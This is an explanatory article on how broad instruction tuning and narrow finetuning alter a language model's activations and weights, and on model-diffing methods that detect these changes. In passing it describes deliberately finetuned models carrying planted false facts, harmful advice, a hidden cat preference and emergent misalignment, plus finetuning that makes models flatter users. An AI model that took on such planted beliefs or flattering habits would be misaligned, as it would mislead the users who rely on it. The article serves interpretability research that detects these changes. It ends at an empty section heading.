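# How Broad Instruction Tuning and Narrow Finetuning Change a Language Model's Internals, and How the Changes Can Be Detected

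## What are broad and narrow finetuning, and how can two versions of a model be compared?

Finetuning takes a trained neural network and continues training its weights on new data. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests, and to adapt an assistant to one field, such as medicine. Researchers also use it to plant a single false fact or habit in a model. The first of these uses, called instruction tuning, draws on many kinds of request, while narrow finetuning uses data that share one topic, format or behaviour. Much AI safety research studies narrowly finetuned models in place of the assistants that people use, so it matters whether the two kinds of finetuning change a network's internals in similar ways.

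### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model looks that number up in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers representing the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

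Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come out differently in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and do not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers speak of a "residual stream". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's step as

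$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) An activation is this vector $h_\ell$ for one token at the output of one layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

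Each layer adds its output to what is already in the residual stream, so an early layer's output stays there and later layers compute with it. Suppose finetuning changes only the weights of layer 3. The activations at layer 3 change, and in general so do the activations at layer 20, even though layer 20's weights are the same as before. A change in activations therefore does not show which layer's weights changed.

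### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may answer or continue with more quiz questions, since both kinds of continuation occur in its training text.

Instruction tuning continues training the model on requests paired with good answers, such as summaries, code, arithmetic, translations, and refusals. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. Preference training typically follows. People or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, for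 instance by an automatic check of a mathematical result, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. All the stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

A developer also has to decide how much of the network to train. Full finetuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

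$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 2,048 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 2,048, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or about 1.6 per cent as many. Researchers can make such additions in every layer or only in a few.

### A scale from one false fact to every kind of request

Synthetic document finetuning is at the narrow end of the scale. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write sets of 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with every document in a set supporting the same false claim. One set gave false tips for baking cakes, such as using an oven temperature of 450 degrees. Another reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had actually rejected. The researchers then trained on the documents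 as if they were more pretraining text, with each set providing about 20 million tokens on a single subject.

In other narrow datasets, the examples share a task or a format rather than a topic. In the taboo datasets that the same study examined, every example comes from a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a hidden word. The "subliminal learning" dataset contains only number sequences, yet training on it gives the model a preference for cats.

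Domain finetuning is broader. The study's examples are three models, each with 3 billion parameters, that handle both images and text. Another group had adapted them to biomedical, food and remote sensing images. Each dataset covers one field, but its questions and answers vary. Instruction tuning is the broadest. Its examples have no single subject in common, though they all consist of a request and a helpful reply.

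The scale from narrow to broad describes the finetuning data. Writers on finetuning also use "broad" to mean a large change in the weights, a change in many layers, or a change in many behaviours. Finetuning can be broad in one of these four senses and narrow in another.

The clearest case of narrow data changing behaviour broadly is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful advice, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the behavioural changes from narrow finetuning as "localized and asymmetric". This description fits the effect of training on a false fact about cakes rather well, but it fits emergent misalignment less well, even though the paper tests its method on ten models that include some with emergent misalignment.

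The size of the weight change is also separate from how broad the training data are. The same 40,000 cake documents can be used with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, or with full finetuning, which doesn't. Varied data doesn't guarantee a large change either. Work from 2020 and 2021 found that finetuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained versions in weight space, though that work predates today's assistants. LoRA can also modify every layer to teach a single fact, and in the example above, changing the weights in layer 3 alone changed the activations of all later layers.

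### Putting a number on narrowness

One way to place a dataset on the scale is to ask how much its texts resemble one another. An embedding model turns each text into a vector $e_i$ that reflects its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dataset self-similarity is the average over all pairs of the $N$ texts:

$$S(D) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

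The cake study computed embeddings with Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B on samples of 500 texts (124,750 distinct pairs). The three domain datasets were less self-similar than the narrow ones. Self-similarity also fell as the researchers mixed more general web text into a false-fact dataset, from one tenth to twice the dataset's original number of samples.

The ordering is more trustworthy than the values. *EmbGen* (2026) ranks three text collections by the same kind of average, and the most concentrated one, a set of city descriptions, has a mean cosine of only 0.149. With another embedding model or other texts, 0.149 might indicate great variety. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. Unrelated texts can have large cosines, a few dimensions of the vector can dominate the result, and longer texts tend to score as more alike.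 A set of 500-token documents might therefore look narrower than a set of short chat replies partly because its texts are longer.

The measure can also miss data that covers many topics but teaches one behaviour. For example, 10,000 answers on law, cooking, physics and travel might all flatter the user slightly. If the embedding model responds mainly to subject matter, the set would score as varied, but training on it would be narrow finetuning by the definition above because the answers share one behaviour.

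### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

To compare two versions of a model, one can run both on the same text and subtract. For a text $x$, at a fixed layer and token position, the activation difference is

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{finetuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The original model is the model that finetuning started from. Instruction tuning starts from the base model, whereas most narrow finetuning in this literature starts from a model that has already been post-trained.

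Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because the two models have the same architecture and one began as a copy of the other, so the 500th number in one activation vector can be compared with the 500th number in the other. The positions would not correspond this way in two models trained separately from random starting weights. The match is still imperfect after finetuning. Barez and colleagues note that the direction in which a model represents a feature can rotate during finetuning, so a difference may reflect old information represented in a new direction as well as new information.

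A single $\delta(x)$ mixes what finetuning does to all texts with what it does to this one. Averaging over $N$ texts keeps the common part:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta(x_i)$$

In the cake study, the researchers used the middle layer and $N = 10{,}000$ samples of general text, and computed a separate average for each of the first five token positions. The Activation Difference Lens, their method for reading what a finetuned model learned, starts from these averages.

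A small example shows what information the average preserves and loses. It uses three texts and activations with two numbers instead of thousands. In the first case, finetuning shifts every activation by the same amount, while in the second it shifts each one in a different direction.

| Text | Original | Finetuned, constant shift | δ | Finetuned, cancelling shifts | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
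| A | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (−1, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| C | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean δ | | | (1, 0) | | (0, 0) |

With the constant shift, the mean is (1, 0) and describes the change on every text perfectly. With the cancelling shifts the mean is zero, although finetuning moved the activations further: the three differences have lengths 2, 1.41 and 1.41, an average of 1.61 against 1 in the constant case. The general relation is

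$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\delta(x_i)\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\delta(x_i) - \bar\delta\|^2$$

The left side is the total change. The first term on the right is the part that all texts share, and the second is the part that varies from text to text. The equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0 for the constant shift and 2.67 = 0 + 2.67 for the cancelling shifts. The mean activation difference can therefore be small even when the change inside the model is large. Instruction tuning might well push the activations for a line of code in one direction and those for a personal question in another.

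### Model diffing and model organisms

This kind of comparison is called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as the study of how finetuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. They give two reasons to study these changes. First, finetuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so they expect its effects to be more limited and easier to understand than the whole network. This has not yet been shown, and they say that conclusive evidence is also lacking for the popular view that finetuning mostly repurposes abilities the base model already has. Second, finetuning makes a model useful but can also make it worse, for instance by teaching it to tell users what they want to hear.

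Researchers can compare two versions of a model by their activations, logits or behaviour. Crosscoders learn a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits that the two models assign to each possible next token. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare behaviour by having a language model describe how the two models' answers differ. Their motive, which applies to the whole field, is that ordinary evaluations test only for what their designers thought of and can miss unexpected changes.

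A method for finding unexpected changes has to be tested on models whose changes are known, but nobody has a full list of what post-training changed in an ordinary assistant. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. One example is the cake model. If a method's output for this model mentions baking, the method has worked, and a grader can score the output against the list of planted facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 organisms built on 7 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six give harmful advice, six play the taboo game and one expresses a love of cats.

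Results from such trials carry over to ordinary assistants only if the organism resembles them in the respect that the method exploits. For example, a method might recover the subject of cakes because training on 40,000 documents about cakes pushed every activation in nearly the same direction, as in the constant shift in the table. The same method might find nothing in an assistant that had picked up an equally worrying habit from a few hundred examples scattered among a million others. The researchers who built the cake model give this warning about their own organisms and those of other groups. The argument for organisms is that one could hardly score a method without them, which is a reason to build more realistic ones rather than give them up.

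The obvious check is to apply the same measurements to ordinary post-training, and here the available models set a limit. A released instruct model has usually been through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the developer often publishes only the first and last versions. The difference between those two is a sum:

$$h_{\text{instruct}} - h_{\text{base}} = (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}) + (h_{\text{preference}} - h_{\text{tuned}}) + (h_{\text{instruct}} - h_{\text{preference}})$$

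With only the base model and the instruct model, one can measure the total change but cannot divide it among the training stages, so a result that a paper attributes to "chat tuning" may come from any of them. The training data are often undisclosed too. For the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the cake study substituted a public instruction dataset from the Tülu 3 project because the real training data were unavailable.

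## Which parts of the network does each kind of finetuning change?

Both kinds of finetuning tend to change the activations of the last layers most. Measurements so far do not show that instruction tuning changes the whole network while narrow finetuning changes only a small part of it. In the one study that compares general assistants with specialist models built from the same base, the specialists' weights changed more. These results depend heavily on the measure, though, and one standard measure ignores the kind of shift shared across inputs that the Activation Difference Lens relies on.

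### A similarity score that ignores shared shifts

Subtracting activations shows how far each text has moved. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the finetuned model still arranges texts relative to one another as the original model did. Take $N$ texts and one layer, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $H$. The product $HH^\top$ has one entry for each pair of texts, and the entry is large when the model gives the two texts similar activations. Linear CKA compares the two models' tables of similarities after centring them:

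$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_o \tilde K_f)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_o^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_f^2)}}, \qquad \tilde K = J H H^\top J, \qquad J = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The subscripts stand for the original and finetuned models, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and multiplying $H$ by $J$ subtracts the average activation from every row. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two arrangements match, even if finetuning has rotated all the activations together or multiplied them all by the same number.

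Now suppose that finetuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, so that $H_f = H_o + \mathbf{1}c^\top$. Because $J\mathbf{1} = 0$,

$$J H_f = J H_o + J\mathbf{1}c^\top = J H_o$$

and CKA is exactly 1, however long $c$ is. For this reason CKA needs a companion, the mean shift $\|\mu_f - \mu_o\|$, which is the distance between the two models' average activations. This is the length of the mean activation difference $\bar\delta$. A model could therefore score a perfect CKA on unrelated text while its mean activation difference pointed straight at cake baking.

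Even together, the mean shift and CKA can understate a change. In the three-text example with cancelling shifts, the mean shift is 0 and CKA is 0.993, although finetuning moved the activations by 1.61 units on average and the original activations were only 2.2 to 3 units long. Three texts in two dimensions are an extreme case, but they show that activations can change substantially even when CKA is 0.99.

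### Where the activations change most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) isolates instruction tuning from the later stages of post-training by comparing open base models with published versions trained only on requests with good answers, without preference training. The researchers used Mistral-7B and OLMo2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They ran both versions of each model on seven benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics, Wikipedia text and programming problems. For CKA, they averaged each text's activations over its tokens and used 1,000 texts per benchmark.

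In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 from layer 0 to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. Zhao and colleagues report a mean shift below 1 in 35 of 40 layers and above 12 in the last five. These mean-shift figures presumably come from a smaller model in the family, since OLMo2-32B has more than 40 layers.

The jump in mean shift from 1 to 12 probably exaggerates the contrast. The shift is an absolute distance, and activations are much larger in the last fifth of these networks than in the middle, in both the base and finetuned models. A shift of 12 may therefore be a modest fraction of a late activation. Cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length, also fell towards the end of the network, so the late change is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

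Other properties hardly differed between the two versions. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use, followed much the same curve before and after finetuning, peaking in the middle layers and falling sharply near the end. Pretraining had already set the general shape of the network's activations.

Single-task finetuning has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) finetuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on one dataset at a time. Two datasets were for classifying the sentiment of reviews, two for answering questions about a passage, and two for English–French translation, with roughly 10,000 to 36,000 training examples each. CKA dropped most in about the last tenth of the layers, to between about 0.7 and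 0.9.

They also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token scores using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This shows how much of the answer one can recover from each layer. Finetuning improved the answers recovered this way mainly in the later layers.

Any finetuning that alters what a model writes is likely to cause changes in the late layers. When Zhao and colleagues used each layer's output to predict the next token, OLMo2-32B's accuracy stayed below 5 per cent throughout the first 50 layers, then rose above 60 per cent on exam questions within the last 14. If the model forms its prediction of the next token in the late layers, finetuning it to write French translations or to be a helpful assistant should change those layers in either case. Late activations also include the effects of changes in earlier layers.

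Li and colleagues found that the layers where attention patterns changed most differed across tasks and models. They compared how each attention head distributed its weight over earlier tokens before and after training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The size of the change varied even more, with average divergences of roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B.

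Domain finetuning is another exception. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran medical models and the models they were finetuned from on 100 million tokens of biomedical articles. For each layer, they recorded which hidden MLP units were active, then counted the edits needed to turn one model's on-off list into the other's. The lists differed little in every model family. The difference rose sharply in the final layers of Llama 3, but it rose and fell throughout Qwen2.5 and spiked in the early layers of Phi-3.5.

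### How far the weights move

To measure changes in the weights directly, Zhao and colleagues finetuned their models on a separate task and computed how far the attention matrices moved in each layer. In OLMo2-13B, every layer moved, from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. This is a much less steep increase than that of the mean shift. The figures exclude the MLP weights, and they describe the extra finetuning run rather than the instruction tuning that produced the released OLMo2 models.

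Tanwar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of broad and domain finetuning. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they compared both the developer's general assistant and a medical model called Aloe with the same base model. Their third medical model, MediPhi, started from an assistant because Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-3.5. They report the cosine similarity between the original and finetuned weights. If the two sets of weights have about the same length, one can convert a cosine into a relative change:

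$$\frac{\|\theta_f - \theta_o\|}{\|\theta_o\|} \approx \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

| Original model | Finetuned model | Cosine | Approximate relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | General assistant | 0.9993 | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B base | Medical (Aloe) | 0.9975 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | General assistant | 0.9999 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Medical (Aloe) | 0.9998 | 2.0% |
| Phi-3.5 assistant | Medical (MediPhi) | 0.9998 | 2.0% |

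In both families with a common base, the medical model changed more from that base than the assistant. The gap in Qwen is small enough for rounding to matter, but neither family supports the idea that finetuning on a narrower subject changes a model less. The medical models also learned to follow instructions, so they are not a clean contrast to instruction tuning. Base Llama 3 stopped writing when it should after 1 per cent of medical answers, compared with 41 per cent for the medical model Aloe.

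These cosines show that finetuning changes the model only slightly. Tanwar and colleagues conclude from them that finetuning modifies only a small subset of the model's directions, but this doesn't follow, because a tiny change spread evenly over all the weights would give the same cosines.

To find out which directions change, they define a tuning vector as the finetuned weights minus the original weights, $\mathcal{T} = \theta_f - \theta_o$. They take each weight matrix in turn and find the main directions of its output by singular value decomposition, keeping enough of them to account for 99.75 per cent of the matrix's squared size. Their alignment score is the share of the tuning vector that lies in those directions:

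$$\mathrm{SSA} = \frac{E_\parallel}{E_\parallel + E_\perp}$$

Here $E_\parallel$ is the squared length inside the original directions and $E_\perp$ is the squared length outside them. The paper's printed formula is a ratio of lengths, but the energies it lists reproduce the scores in the form given here. A high score means that finetuning mostly strengthened or weakened directions the matrix already used.

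In the medical Llama model, the four attention matrices scored between 0.75 and 0.97. In the MLP, the "down" matrix, which writes the result back to the residual stream, scored 0.975. The "gate" and "up" matrices, which determine how strongly each hidden unit responds, scored 0.278 and 0.281. Tanwar and colleagues infer that finetuning re-weights existing directions in attention and writes new information into the MLP.

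A simpler explanation is the shapes of the matrices. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices turn a vector of 4,096 numbers into one of 14,336, so their outputs can span at most 4,096 of the 14,336 directions. A random update would therefore score at most about 4,096/14,336, or 0.286, which is almost what the medical model scored. The down matrix has the opposite shape, so its output has only 4,096 numbers. The original down matrix already uses nearly all of those directions, so almost any update would score close to 1.

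The medical Qwen model fits the same explanation, since its scores of 0.195 and 0.211 are close to the limit of 0.189 for a random update. Versions of Qwen trained for code and mathematics scored well above the limit, at 0.33 to 0.46, so their gate and up matrices partly built on existing directions. The medical models' scores are weak evidence that the MLP has a special role in storing new knowledge.

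Tanwar and colleagues also subtract the tuning vector from the medical models and report that performance falls. By definition, this subtraction restores the original weights, so the test compares each medical model with the model it came from. For Llama, the average over ten medical tests fell from 72.4 to 25.3. But base Llama, which has the same weights as the model after subtraction, scored 69.5 in their separate evaluation, so most of the apparent loss must come from differences in prompting or scoring. The two figures for base Qwen, 74.4 and 75.2, are much closer.

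### Large changes and important changes

The layers that change most need not be the ones that do the work. Li and colleagues tested this with edge attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each connection between components contributes to an answer. They made a damaged copy of each input, for instance by masking "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". The score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

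$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x \left\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\; a_v(x) - a_v(x') \right\rangle \right|$$

where $a_v(x)$ is the activation at $v$ on the intact input, $a_v(x')$ is the activation after damage arriving through $u$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. The gradient says how sensitive that preference is to $v$, so the product estimates what the damage would cost without running the model again for every connection.

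The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90 per cent of task performance. To check the estimates, the researchers fed those connections the damaged activations, and performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered performance by 44 to 67 per cent, so the method finds important connections, although the network is fragile in general.

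These connections clustered in a few layers, whereas the changes in attention were more spread out. Attention often changed most in layers that did not have the highest scores, and Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because edge attribution patching measures how much a component matters to the finetuned model, rather than how much the change in that component matters. It can therefore find components that formed during pretraining and didn't change during finetuning. For example, an attention head that already copied names from a passage could be essential for question answering without having changed.

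Swapping parts between the two models gives an estimate of the second quantity. Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in one version of OLMo2-13B with the corresponding blocks from the other. On exam questions, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The largest of these changes is three questions in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues see a pattern that favours the middle layers, but the safer reading is that instruction tuning made little difference to this kind of test, whichever layers it changed.

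In their second experiment, which produced larger effects, they divided the network into fifths and placed LoRA additions in only some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B reached an accuracy of 0.375 with additions in one intermediate fifth and 0.28 with additions in every layer. OLMo2-1B scored 0.135 with additions only in the last fifth and 0.19 with additions in every layer. So the last layers, where activations differ most after instruction tuning, were a poor place to train a new skill. A small measured change in the middle layers can still alter everything that later layers compute.

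Li and colleagues also provide some causal evidence about interference between tasks. Finetuning on one task generally harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm was greater when the two tasks relied on the same connections. When the researchers froze the shared components during training, performance on the second task improved by 2 to 84 per cent relative to ordinary full finetuning. A control that froze an equal number of other components would make the comparison more convincing, since any freezing limits how much the model can change.

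### What post-training keeps and what it alters

Two models can have nearly identical weights and still use them differently, so some researchers have traced particular kinds of information through the network. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had each model judge whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the activations for the true statement and inserted them, one layer and token at a time, into the run on the false one. If an insertion pushed the answer towards "TRUE", they inferred that the location carried the relevant fact.

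The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the correlations for Llama ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, both for the full assistant and for a version with supervised finetuning only. Before computing the correlations, the researchers set values in the weaker half of the range to zero, so the correlations mainly reflect the strongest locations. At individual locations, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, correlations this high would be unlikely if post-training had moved factual knowledge to other layers.

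Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The maps had not shown this difference. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's way of representing facts and adds new ways that the base model can't use.

They also computed a "truthfulness direction", the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. On six datasets, classifiers built from the base model's direction and the assistant's direction differed by less than 4 percentage points in accuracy on the assistant's activations. Adding either direction to those activations flipped the assistant's answers about equally effectively. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed much more between the two models. All the truthfulness tests use short,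 unambiguous statements that the model labels "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they provide little evidence about how an assistant handles a disputed question or a long answer.

An earlier study, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Xuansheng Wu and colleagues, 2024), examined attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs) and emphasised change more. According to the summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), its two main findings are that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads to pick up relationships between instructions and verbs, and that it rotates feed-forward directions towards the tasks users ask for.

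Later work supports these claims only indirectly. Li and colleagues confirm that finetuning changes attention, but they also find this after single-task training, so the change is not specific to instruction tuning. The low alignment scores in the medical models' MLPs don't appear to be evidence of new feed-forward directions once the shapes of the matrices are taken into account. None of these studies measures instruction–verb relationships again.

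Behavioural results from Ren and Wang's experiment suggest that post-training can affect quite basic processing. They had 7 base models and 8 instruct models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, classify a list of nouns as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

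By the fourth appearance, this margin had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, regardless of how many words came between repetitions. Instruct models mostly gained less, and in most of them the gain shrank as the gap between repetitions grew. In two instruct models, repetition made the answers worse. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the list with dots, base models still gained 0.7 on average, while instruct models lost 2.4.

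Ren and Wang then disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the gain. In base Llama 3 the gain fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but in the instruct version it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. They suggest that both versions retrieve the earlier word and that the instruct model then makes less use of it. The ablation is weaker evidence for the instruct models because attention hardly predicted their gains, so the ten disabled heads may have been the wrong ones.

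The cause of the difference is also unclear. It could be the chat format, which was used only for the instruct models' prompts, or any stage of post-training. The study also did not include narrowly finetuned models, which might have lost the same effect.

### Broad and narrow finetuning on equal terms

Instruction tuning changes the whole network in the weak sense that measurements so far show no block of layers that it leaves untouched. The same seems to hold for full finetuning on a single task. However, the CKA, cosine and mean-shift results suggest that instruction tuning changes some depths more than others.

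The CKA of 0.94 at the end of OLMo2-32B is higher than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Li and colleagues found, but this difference doesn't show that narrow finetuning changes the late layers more than broad instruction tuning does. Zhao and colleagues averaged each text's activations over its tokens before computing CKA, which can cancel differences that point in opposite directions, while Li and colleagues compared individual tokens. Li and colleagues also used much smaller models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and computed CKA on the same kinds of text they had trained on, where one would expect the largest change.

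The starting model matters as well. Most of these comparisons start from a base model, whereas researchers usually plant a false fact in a model that is already an assistant. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) reports that further training of instruct models often improves them only marginally and sometimes makes them worse, so the same data may well affect the two kinds of model differently.

None of these studies includes a model trained on a single false fact. A fair comparison would involve training one copy of a base model on varied requests and another on the cake documents for the same number of steps, then running both on the same unrelated text. The results should include CKA at each layer and the mean shift divided by the typical length of an activation vector. This comparison would not show whether the late layers differ because their own weights changed or because they receive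 different activations from earlier layers. Distinguishing these causes would require feeding one model's activations into the other's late layers.

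## Do the late layers depend on the earlier layers in the same way after each kind?

In the released models that researchers have compared, the late layers depend on the earlier layers differently after broad instruction tuning than after narrow finetuning. The late layers of general assistants work much better on activations from their own early layers than on activations from the base model, while those of a mathematics model built from the same base work about equally well on both. The breadth of the training data may not be the cause of this difference, because a controlled experiment produced a large shift just by changing how the prompts asked for the same answers.

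### A circuit that finetuning strengthened

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind, on entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to say what one of them contains. Llama-7B, a base model, answered 66 per cent of these prompts correctly, and Vicuna, a version finetuned on user conversations, answered 67 per cent. Two versions finetuned only on arithmetic, Goat (with LoRA) and FLoat (with full finetuning), reached 82 per cent.

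In the base model, 72 attention heads could do the task as well as the whole model when the outputs of all other heads were replaced with averages. The same 72 heads preserved 97 per cent of Vicuna's accuracy, 89 per cent of Goat's and 88 per cent of FLoat's, while random sets of the same size scored close to zero. The arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, also came to use more heads. Their own circuits contained 175, including nearly all of the original 72.

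Prakash and colleagues next copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into the base model as it processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch a box's contents was enough to raise the base model to the finetuned models' accuracy. They conclude that finetuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

However, the copied outputs also reflect changes in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the finetuned heads would have done better on the base model's activations.

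### Crossing early and late layers

*Same Targets, Different Computation*, a preprint by Zhou (2026), tests this by splitting the network at a fixed layer. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the activations that the early layers of the base and finetuned models produce at the split, and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be the models' late layers. Feeding each set of activations into each set of late layers gives four combinations. In the two that mix the models, one model's activations replace the other's at every token position, and the other model's late layers compute everything after the split.

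To score the combinations, Zhou gives both original models the same prompt and lets each choose its most probable token, one step at a time, until they disagree. The finetuned model's choice at that point is $t^+$ and the base model's is $t^-$. The score is the margin between their logits:

$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

Replacing the base model's late layers with the finetuned ones then has two possible effects, depending on which early layers came before:

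$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_D,L_B)$$

The upstream-dependence interaction is the difference $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. If $C$ is near zero, the finetuned late layers have about the same effect on both models' activations. If $C$ is positive, they have a larger effect on the finetuned model's activations.

Zhou measured this in five pairs of base and instruct models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Zhou split each network into early and late layers at about 60 per cent of its depth. Half of the 600 prompts were conversational, and the rest tested formatting and safety. The table gives the average margins relative to the unmodified base model. The value for finetuned early layers with base late layers was calculated from the reported effects by subtraction.

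| Early layers | Late layers | Margin relative to base model (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 |
| Base | Finetuned | 0.759 |
| Finetuned | Base | 2.552 |
| Finetuned | Finetuned | 4.991 |

So $\Delta_B$ is 0.759, $\Delta_D$ is 4.991 − 2.552 = 2.439, and

$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680 \text{ logits}$$

The finetuned late layers had 31 per cent as much effect on the base model's activations as on their own model's. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral. Swapping in the finetuned late layers made $t^+$ the most probable token in 22 per cent of cases when the early layers came from the base model, and in 51 per cent when they came from the finetuned model.

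The table also shows that the finetuned early layers moved the margin by 2.552 logits, about half of the total, even when combined with the base model's late layers. So although activations differ most near the end of the network, much of what changes the next token happens before the cut.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found something similar by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Post-training changed how models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the early layers were responsible for this change. The middle layers mattered most for judging whether negated statements were true.

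The formula for $C$ treats early and late layers symmetrically, so an interaction of 1.680 also means that the finetuned early layers have 1.680 logits more effect when the finetuned late layers follow them. This shows that the two sets of changes work better together, but not that one was made to suit the other.

### Seven models from one base

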